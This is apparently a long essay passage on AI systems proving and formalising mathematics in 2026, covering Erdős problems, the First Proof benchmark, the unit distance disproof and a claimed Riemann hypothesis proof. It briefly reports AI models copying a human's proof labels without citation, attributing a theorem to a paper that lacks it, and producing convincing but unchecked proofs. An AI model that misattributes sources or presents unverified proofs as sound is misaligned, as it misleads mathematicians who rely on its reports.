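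The new code is also verbose. Gonthier's group wrote about 600 lines for each page of the books it followed, including all the background algebra. Axiom's agents wrote nearly 2,900 lines per page for the classification and over 2,000 for the Stacks Project. This comparison is rough because the languages differ, but *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found a similar difference within Lean by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs with Mathlib. A proof can often be shortened by establishing a repeated piece once and then reusing it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening possible this way, and OpenAI's achieve 31%. Part of the gap comes from heavier use of automatic tactics, but with those proofs set aside, the figures are still 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI. Many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs are also unnecessary, and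 removing them would make 40% of the proofs smaller, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

Mathematicians find a proof's ideas in its intermediate claims, so padding of this kind makes the proof harder to learn from as well as longer. It also makes the proof harder to maintain, because Lean and Mathlib change constantly and a change to a basic definition can break proofs that depend on it. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores. Agents may well be able to do the repairs, and if a formal proof takes only eleven days of computing, it might be simpler to produce a new one every few years than to maintain the old one. Nobody has yet had to try this on millions of lines.

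Buzzard still has most of his work to do. His grant commits him to getting the foundations of modern number theory into Mathlib and to building a document in which people can explore the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is not the proof Claude formalised. He doubts that Anthropic will do that for him.

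## Who led when AI proved new theorems?

When agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, everyone knew whose ideas they were using. It is often unclear whose ideas are behind a new theorem, because a model may have found the argument itself or taken it from a published paper, and a mathematician may have steered the model. In 2026 language models produced hundreds of new results, and people had to work out who had done what.

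### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on the website erdosproblems.com. Many are easy to state and had received little attention, so they became a popular target for AI.

The first big claim about AI and the Erdős problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. The search was useful, but people had already found the proofs, so the model had only assisted.

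An old solution is harder to notice when the model writes its own proof. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised the proofs in Lean. Liu points out that one of the problems, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 Olympiad team selection test.

The claim of an AI solution held up better for Problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system is recognised as having solved autonomously. People thought the proof relied on a human observation until Terence Tao vouched that it did not. The forum member KoishiChan, who had found earlier proofs of other results credited to AI, then searched for an earlier proof of this one and found none. The paper concedes that one may still exist. Liu calls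 the problem minor and says it was solved with known methods.

In a study published in February, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems and solved four open ones on its own. Haggstrom's *A paradigm shift in mathematics* quotes Timothy Gowers, who had written by May that it was no longer possible to laugh these results off. Gowers wrote that if a problem had an easy solution that people had missed, a model was now likely to find it. He added that the models' cleverer arguments usually had precedents, but that the same is true of a lot of good human mathematics.

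### First Proof

Open problems are a poor test of AI because nobody knows in advance how hard they are, and a company can keep quiet about its failures. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried a different approach with *First Proof*. They took ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published, posted them online with encrypted answers, and gave everyone a week to solve them.

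According to Harvard FAS, the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems. OpenAI's internal model got about five right, and a majority of expert assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions. But the organisers found some submissions almost impossible to check, and often could not tell how much a mathematician had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts.

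For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They had first tried the problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none solved any. Each competing system then had 24 hours for the whole set, with no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

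| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil might have solved seven, but technical errors stopped it from submitting anything for one problem that ChatGPT solved. On the nine problems that both attempted, *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system solved six at about $350 per problem, while ChatGPT alone solved four at about $12 per problem. The UCLA system solved the same five problems as ChatGPT but cost about forty times as much.

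The referees' reports show more clearly than the scores who found the route to a proof. Problem 5 was to determine whether an equation for heat flow, with random noise and a sharp push at zero, can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to show that it cannot. The machine, ProofCouncil, clearly found its own route, because its proof was different and established a stronger intermediate result. The proof cost $313, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

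Problem 2 was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published, after working on it on and off for about four years. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the new version fairly quickly. Three systems passed, all by adapting his proof, so the route was mostly Schwartz's. Two of them reused even his labels for points without citing him, and the organisers write that a journal would have flagged such a paper for plagiarism.

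A recurring complaint was that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hard ones. For Problem 4, which no system solved, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. Guth's paper does not contain the theorem, which was practically the statement ChatGPT had to prove.

Results improved quickly. In the third batch, released in October, ProofCouncil passed nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, while the other three systems passed four, three and none. Jiang and colleagues warn against combining these scores with the earlier ones, because the problems and the marking had changed. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, the system that passed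 three, declined to submit anything for five problems.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, calls it absurd that AI companies fund a supposedly neutral test of their own products. The organisers accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and used some of the money for research grants to referees. But the referees did not know whose solutions they were reading, and the organisers published the referees' reports along with the costs and logs, which makes favouritism difficult. The project's more serious limitation is that people chose every question and already knew it had a fairly short answer. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures at least as important as proving them, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing the ability to find them.

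### The unit distance conjecture

Nobody had that assurance about Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, so there are about 2n pairs.

Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside the original grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into 1, so these points have 16 neighbours instead of four. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying it by another prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours. But each extra prime makes the distance longer, so the grid must be bigger. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n, and eventually more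 slowly than n¹·⁰¹ or any other fixed power of n above the first. Erdős conjectured that this upper limit holds for every arrangement.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how. One can treat each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. Erdős stayed in this number system and used more and more primes, while the model fixed its primes and moved to larger and larger number systems, whose elements are also points in the plane. As suitable systems grow, a prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors. Combining these factors in different ways produces many numbers u of length 1, so any two points x and x + u are one unit apart.

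If f measures the size of the number system, the construction has at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ pairs at unit distance, where A and B stay the same as f grows. The conjecture fails if A is larger than B. For example, if B were 100 and A were 110, n points would have at least n¹·⁰² such pairs however large f is, because log 110 / log 100 is about 1.02. In the version Alon and colleagues worked out, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

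The difficulty is enlarging the number system without spreading its elements too thinly. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of suitable systems, and other researchers had used such towers in coding theory. The model's new step was to apply them to a problem in the plane.

The model produced the proof in one go, and people then improved the wording with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory, to check the proof. He and eight others, including Gowers and Bloom, published a shorter proof with comments. One of them, Will Sawin, saw that a single prime is enough where the model had used several.

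Their comments also explain why people had missed the construction. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few tried to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman had tried, using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere. Sawin shows that the natural first generalisation gives the same bound as Erdős's grid in every fixed number system, so there was no sign that changing the system would help. The model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, and tried many ideas before finding the one that worked.

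Gowers measured the machine's contribution by asking what hints an expert would have needed to find the proof. The first would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to Gowers. Sawin suggested another, which was to use larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for the best human work on a related Erdős problem. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

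Melanie Matchett Wood thought these mathematicians could have found the counterexample themselves a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for it as they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. Her argument makes the proof seem less difficult, but it also shows that the machine led by giving experts a reason to look in a place they had ignored. Sawin then asked whether the method could work for two neighbouring problems and found serious obstacles in both.

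### OpenAI's releases from August to December

On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten more open problems from its unreleased model Astra. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists three Erdős problems among them, along with a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an infinite group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. Another result was that non-sofic groups exist, which are groups that arrangements of finitely many objects cannot approximate well. Bloom rated the ten results above the unit distance disproof.

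According to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised the results. Lean accepted all ten. But Liu reports that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. If they were right, part of the approach was theirs. Lean cannot settle this question because its kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, not where it came from.

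OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October. According to Liu, they belong to 372 families of related results. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and its models took an average of three hours per result. Just under half came with Lean proofs. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, the checking system he helped to develop, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

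All 722 manuscripts list "OpenAI" as the author. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that the company left out the mathematicians it employs to show off its product's creativity. Because they are not named, readers cannot tell whether they only supplied the questions or also helped with the answers.

On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists count two spaces as the same if their points can be matched continuously in both directions, without tearing or gluing. A smooth matching must also have no corners. Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that every four-dimensional space of a certain easily tested kind matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously. The conjecture was that if such a space is smooth, it also matches the sphere smoothly. OpenAI's internal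 model constructed exotic spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

The release consists of six papers, again with "OpenAI" as the only author, according to 凤凰网's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026). Lean has accepted a formal proof of the central theorem, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, puts the papers at about 465 pages and describes two approaches, one from knot theory and one from gauge theory, which originated in physics. The formal proof takes a different route from the paper it accompanies and proves only that a counterexample exists, while the papers construct infinitely many exotic spheres. The conjecture is therefore false, but somebody still has to check most of the 465 pages, which OpenAI describes as raw research material.

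### The same problem with and without guidance

In a few cases, we can compare what a machine did alone with what people did, or with what it did under their direction. Ronnie Cheng's matroid theorem is the clearest comparison between a person and a machine. Danus found an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's paper. Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, sees this as the start of a crisis, because Cheng's paper was typical of the specialised work that makes up most research. But Cheng had chosen the problem and knew that it had a solution.

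Expert advice made less difference than one might expect in the Pharos test described earlier. It saved Pharos some time but led to the same proof, and it was not enough for the model to succeed without Pharos. The software around the model seems to have mattered more. In another of Liu's comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave only an incomplete answer to a question about polynomials of matroids, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found a counterexample in five hours. People wrote that software, including its instructions on how to approach a problem, so even an unattended run benefits from human guidance. These few selected cases do not show how often advice helps.

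People can also contribute through their earlier work, without taking part themselves. In May Gowers gave GPT-5.5 Pro some research questions that interested him. In under two hours, with no one steering it, the model improved on a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Gowers compared the new result to a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis, but said that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

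The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is at the other extreme. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a mathematician who framed the question and guided Claude through repeated attempts. Nobody has published an attempt without such guidance to compare it with.

The table shows who did each of the four tasks in the main cases.

| Case | Choosing the question | Finding the route | Checking | Explaining |
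|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's ten Erdős problems, 2025 | Erdős | earlier authors | earlier authors | earlier authors |
| Erdős Problem 728 | Erdős | AI | Lean | a separate write-up |
| First Proof, second batch | the contributors | AI, sometimes from published proofs | referees | AI, often poorly |
| Unit distance conjecture | Erdős | AI | mathematicians | AI, then mathematicians |
| Ten results of August | OpenAI, from known open problems | AI, though others claim some ideas | Lean | people with AI |
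| 722 manuscripts of October | OpenAI, which tried about 4,000 problems | AI, with unknown human help | Lean for just under half | AI |
| Four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | topologists | AI | Lean, for the central theorem | AI, in unpolished papers |

In every case except the ten that were misreported, a machine supplied at least part of the approach. This guides mathematicians only if they then follow that approach, as they did with the unit distance construction. They have hardly had time to do so with most of the October manuscripts.

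### How many problems, and out of how many attempts?

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 in total, and the most in any one of those years was four.

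The same analysis provides evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Gowers had been relieved in May that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He thought a proof would have suggested deeper insight.

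Other lists give different totals. Pagel, with Claude's help, counted solved problems using Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems. She found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none solved with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. One of the 13 is a proposed theory of quantum gravity, which is not a theorem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 50 open-problem results that involved AI, 14 of them on Erdős problems, and warns against treating the list as a definitive count. The totals depend on what counts as a problem, but both Pagel's and djbinder's counts show a sudden jump in 2026.

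None of these counts includes failures. Tao (2026) warns in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that most public evidence about AI's abilities comes from uncontrolled conditions, in which people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made, how much human help they had and the computing cost, and sometimes whether the answer was already in the literature. He names First Proof's second batch as a controlled test.

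In its August release, OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. If the model had tried 100 problems at the same average cost, the bill would have been about $20,000 and the success rate 10%. The October release did give the number of problems tried, roughly 4,000. Before subtracting errors, the 372 families amount to about 9% of that total and the 722 manuscripts to about 18%.

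A low success rate matters less to a company whose computers can make many attempts than to a mathematician who has a single problem and must decide whether to trust the answer. Wood warned that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared for this. Tao writes that the Erdős problems site already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet come forward to check and vouch for. In several cases, the submitters said they were not qualified to judge the proofs.

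## Do machines choose the questions and invent the concepts?

People posed the questions behind nearly all the AI results of 2026. A machine guides mathematicians in the strictest sense when it produces a question or concept that they then take up. Graffiti did this on a small scale with its inequalities about graphs. Language models can write far more questions than anyone can read, about any part of mathematics, so the hard part is telling which ones deserve a mathematician's time.

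### Problems by the hundred

In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) used two language models to produce 665 problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. One model wrote a problem and explained why it was good. The other looked for logical flaws and known theorems, and judged whether the problem was deep, simple to state and likely to connect different fields. The first model then revised its problem until the second accepted it.

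Chen and Jiang write that people checked the problems and found many of them new to experts and worth studying, but do not say how many. They concede that the problems are "not so exciting" and that none resembles the Poincaré conjecture, which they gave as a model in their instructions.

One of their two published examples includes a question that a known result answers, and neither model caught this. The problem is about infinite spaces that never curve like a saddle. Every such space has a finite core, called its soul, and the problem ends with the question of whether a soul can be an exotic sphere. In 1974, Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer described an exotic sphere that never curves like a saddle. Multiplying it by a straight line gives an infinite space of the right kind with that sphere as its soul, so the answer is yes. Other parts of the problem are harder, but a model that passes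 such a question is a weak check on whether a problem is open.

In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026) had an agent study how theorems build on one another. The agent starts from one paper and follows citations backwards and forwards. It records the setting, assumptions and conclusion of each relevant theorem, and what changed when one theorem built on another. It then looks for a natural next change.

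One starting paper was about Wythoff Nim, in which two players take turns removing counters from two piles. A player takes any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses from (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and so on, if the opponent plays well. The paper proves that after relabeling finitely many positions as won or lost, the losing positions far out still follow the old pattern, shifted by a whole number. An agent working without the method tried to extend this to a family of related games, found that whole-number shifts failed, and went back to the original game. The agent using the method ran into the same failure but kept following citations. It found a theorem two citations away with fractional shifts for some of the related games, and proposed a conjecture that covers both results.

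Kambhamettu and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on 30 papers. Three language models judged the conjectures, and in 90 comparisons they preferred the new method's 50 times and the other's 29 times, with 11 ties. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and who didn't know which method had produced which conjecture, preferred the new method's for eight of them. The mathematician's preference is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least eight heads in 12 tosses about one time in five. The model judges also found the new method's conjectures more significant but less plausible, and nobody has proved any of them.

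Lean can do some of the filtering. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) checks that a conjecture compiles, that a search of Mathlib does not find it, and that a standard automatic tactic cannot immediately prove it. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) first scores each candidate out of ten for novelty, significance and how fundamental it is. The Lean checks remove junk, as Graffiti's filters did, but a statement that passes them all may still not interest anyone.

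### Can a machine learn mathematicians' taste?

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) examined which theorems people single out. Contributors to Mathlib mark some theorems as the main results of a file, put some on lists such as Wiedijk's 100 theorems, and refer to some by name. Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to predict these choices from features such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof and the number of subfields the proof draws on. Given a marked and an unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the model ranks the marked one higher 78% of the time. For listed and named theorems, the figure is 83%. Adding a count of how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions.

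Mathematicians' taste is therefore partly predictable, and Gangloff found that it hardly differs between subfields. But the model identifies main results mostly from their proofs, which conjectures do not yet have. A system trained on past choices may also favour similar ones. Gangloff writes that AI's contributions in 2026, including the unit distance construction, came from pursuing fixed objectives within a relatively fixed conceptual framework, and that models do not yet explore mathematics by choosing which definitions to write down.

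Lenat wrote AM's rules for rating concepts by hand. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) replaces such rules with EvoAbstract, a method in which a language model develops the measure of interest. The resulting measures were much better than hand-written ones at leading a program to concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) tests whether agents can arrive at the Euler characteristic, the number behind Euler's formula for solids, from data about solids and some linear algebra. People already know the concepts in these tests, which makes the results easy to score but means they cannot show that a machine would recognise a valuable new concept.

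### What machines add to people's questions

The AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system, starts from a question its user brings. A coordinating agent first discusses the question with the user and suggests goals, which the user has to approve (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026, *AI co-mathematician*). Other agents then search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs in parallel, and reviewer agents must accept each report before it counts as finished.

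Marc Lackenby, who had worked on the knot theorem with DeepMind, asked the system about an open problem on finite groups from a published list. One can define a group by generators and equations, and the problem was whether every finite group has a definition in which dropping any one equation makes the group infinite. The system wrote a proof, but a reviewer agent found a gap in it. Lackenby saw that the strategy was very clever and knew how to fill the gap, so every finite group does have such a definition.

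The system slightly improved a question for another user, G. Bérczi, who brought several conjectures about the coefficients of certain expansions. An agent calculated examples, found that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2, and then wrote a proof of a corrected version. People are still checking that proof. A third user, S. Rezchikov, valued the system for quickly showing him that an idea would not work. He said he could easily have spent a week on it otherwise. These are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues report that other mathematicians found the system less useful.

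AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, requires even more from its user, who supplies a problem and a program that scores possible answers. A language model writes many variations of a program that searches for answers, the scorer ranks them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems they picked from the literature. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases and beat it in several.

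One of these problems is set in a space of p³ points, whose coordinates are remainders on division by a prime p. A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. A random construction leaves out about 2p² log p points. AlphaEvolve found a promising construction, but it used surfaces too complicated for Gemini Deep Think to analyse easily. Terence Tao and his co-authors simplified the surfaces by hand and added some randomness, which raised the number of points left out to about 2.44p² log p. In *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025), he writes that people produced the final proofs but the two systems inspired the first ideas.

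AlphaEvolve depended heavily on advice. In the two-dimensional version, it failed to match a known construction until the researchers told it what size was possible. Georgiev and colleagues found that it always did much better when an expert on the problem used it.

The clearest case of a machine supplying a concept comes from Pharos. Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch were working on two problems, one about networks of locally shortest paths that balance at every junction, and the other about point particles that collide like billiard balls. Liu reports that Bosch suggested a common framework might fit both. Given this suggestion, Pharos wrote a manuscript in less than an hour that unified the two problems under one definition, based on Hamiltonian mechanics, a standard way of describing motion. Claude Fable 5.1 had failed to find such a framework on its own.

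Shelley and Bosch then asked Pharos to sharpen their bounds, which grow exponentially. It lowered the upper bound on the base of the exponential from 8 to 3.98 and, for a relaxed version of the problem, raised the lower bound from about 1.26 to 1.32. So the definition was useful as well as tidy, but the idea of looking for it and the name "collision systems" both came from people.

### How automation could rewrite concepts

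Machines could also change the concepts of mathematics without proposing any. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh (2025) argues that machines compete with concepts because both save mental effort. A concept such as "group" packs many ideas into one that a person can hold in mind, often by drawing on an intuition people already have. If a machine can do a long routine calculation, people have less reason to invent a concept that avoids it. He gives the example of an elaborate theory that he and a co-author built to decide whether a single sign was plus or minus, which they would not have bothered to do if a machine could have found the sign.

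Venkatesh compares his solution of a 2024 Olympiad problem with AlphaProof's. The problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. He looked at remainders on division by a prime, as number theorists usually do, because division and logarithms then work much as they do in school algebra. This led him to the primes that divide ab + 1.

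AlphaProof worked directly with remainders on division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime. In these remainders, ab counts as −1, and the powers of a and b repeat in cycles. For infinitely many n, aⁿ counts as −b and bⁿ as −a, so ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a. Since their greatest common divisor is the same for all large n, ab + 1 must divide both for all large n. But for infinitely many other n, aⁿ and bⁿ both count as 1, so ab + 1 must divide both b + 1 and a + 1. That is possible only if a = b = 1. AlphaProof's proof did not need the concept of arithmetic with a prime, which suits Venkatesh's mind.

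Concepts have changed with the means of calculation before. Around 1900, Heinrich Weber built a theory of certain highly symmetric functions on one he called f, together with two companions. Modern textbooks use a single function, j, which follows simpler rules. Weber calculated by hand, though, and the values of f are much easier to handle. At √−11, the two functions are roots of these polynomials:

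```text
f:  x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2
j:  x³ − 1122662608x² + 270413882112x − 653249011576832
```

In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, used the relations between Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death. Weber's work contained imprecisions and Heegner was an outsider, but Venkatesh suspects the proof was also disregarded partly because Weber's explicit style had gone out of fashion. Concepts chosen for hand calculation had made the proof possible, and it may have become harder to appreciate after mathematicians adopted different concepts.

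Venkatesh thinks automation could rewrite mathematics so thoroughly that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would hardly understand each other. He says his historical examples are not directly about machines, and they show only that such a rewriting is possible. People would still need concepts to talk to one another, and perhaps to machines, and this need should slow the change.

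### Will people go on choosing?

Jacob Tsimerman expects machines to take over this work too. Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026* that he ended his Fields Medal lecture in July by suggesting that AI will become superhuman at mathematics within the next few years and will propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. He believes that "some version of maths as it exists today will be lost". Tsimerman had just announced that he was taking a break from mathematics to work for Google DeepMind, so he has a stake in the forecast. He also has first-hand knowledge of the machines' work, because he was one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof.

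Speakers at a Stanford symposium that spring took a different view. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) describes a rough consensus that defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter "remain human". They were mainly judging the present, before most of the year's big results, so their view doesn't contradict a forecast for the next few years. Some attendees were also working to change how much of this remains human. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to build an AI co-author that can propose useful abstractions.

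Venkatesh quotes an old argument that the choice of questions and concepts must remain human. Edward Huntington, the logician whose axioms led to the Robbins problem, pointed out that axioms determine the answer to a question but never require anyone to ask it, and he concluded that questions and definitions come from "human volition". He was right that logic alone cannot select them, but a language model also learns from what people have written, including which questions they thought worth asking. Gangloff's results suggest that some of that judgement can be learned. The choice is more likely to remain human if mathematics exists for people. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said at the July congress that mathematicians prove things because they are interesting, and that a story makes them interesting. A machine could suggest such a story, but people would decide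 whether it interested them.

### Drifting towards what machines can solve

Even a machine that proposes nothing can influence what people work on, because people tend to choose problems their tools can handle. AlphaEvolve works best when a score shows whether an answer is improving. Georgiev and colleagues imagine researchers labelling some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard" and marking others as promising, which would direct later work. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention a system that already collects open problems from the literature and ranks them for models to attempt. The rush to Erdős problems looks like another case of people choosing problems that suit their tools.

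Venkatesh describes an earlier case, in which Huntington and others in the early twentieth century studied different sets of axioms for the same structure, such as a group, and checked that no axiom was superfluous. Interest faded by about 1930 and revived two decades later with electronic computers, because the questions suited machines better than people. Otter's single equation for groups came out of this revival. Venkatesh writes that he could never use it in his course, so computers could revive a subject without drawing most mathematicians into it.

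Machines may also drive mathematicians away from the problems that machines solve. Liu expects work that machines can easily do to lose its value, at least when departments hire. He describes a group of mathematicians whose strategy is to keep finding what AI does badly and work on that. Both effects influence what mathematicians study, but neither is guidance in the strict sense, because the machines don't choose the problems.

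### What would show that a machine had led?

The evidence would have to start with a record of where the idea came from. Pharos stores its users' instructions word for word, so Bosch's suggestion can be separated from the machine's definition. It is harder to rule out that a model took an idea from its training data. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) considers training groups of artificial mathematicians only on older mathematics and comparing the concepts they form with those in human history. It adds that telling a fully trained model to forget later mathematics would not have the same effect.

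People outside the project would then have to take up the idea. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) sets out criteria for a machine that makes discoveries by itself. Among other things, the machine should propose definitions and give reasons for its selection, for example by estimating how much each new theorem shortens other proofs. A machine could meet these criteria even if nobody else used its work. Better evidence would be independent papers that use its definition, extend it or ask new questions about it, as the papers on Graffiti's conjectures did. Researchers could use Gangloff's method to check whether later authors state the machine's results in their introductions.

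Publicity could also produce such papers, since a famous company's conjecture will attract attention whatever its merits. A fairer test would mix machine-made and human-made problems from the same field in one list, hide their origin, and record which ones people had worked on after several years. The blind comparison by Kambhamettu and colleagues is a small step towards this, but stating a preference takes an expert far less effort than working on a problem for months. For collision systems, the evidence to look for is use of the definition by anyone besides Shelley and Bosch.

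## What does a proof that nobody understands give mathematicians?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof as correct. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's reaction: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

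### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for many values of s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which encodes the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, a standard estimate gives 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

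Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In slightly simplified form, it is:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line takes any zero s of the zeta function. The third excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also 1, where the function has no finite value and Mathlib has to assign it a value. A list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics included the Riemann hypothesis as a one-line Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and Alpöge's code in effect replaces that `sorry`.

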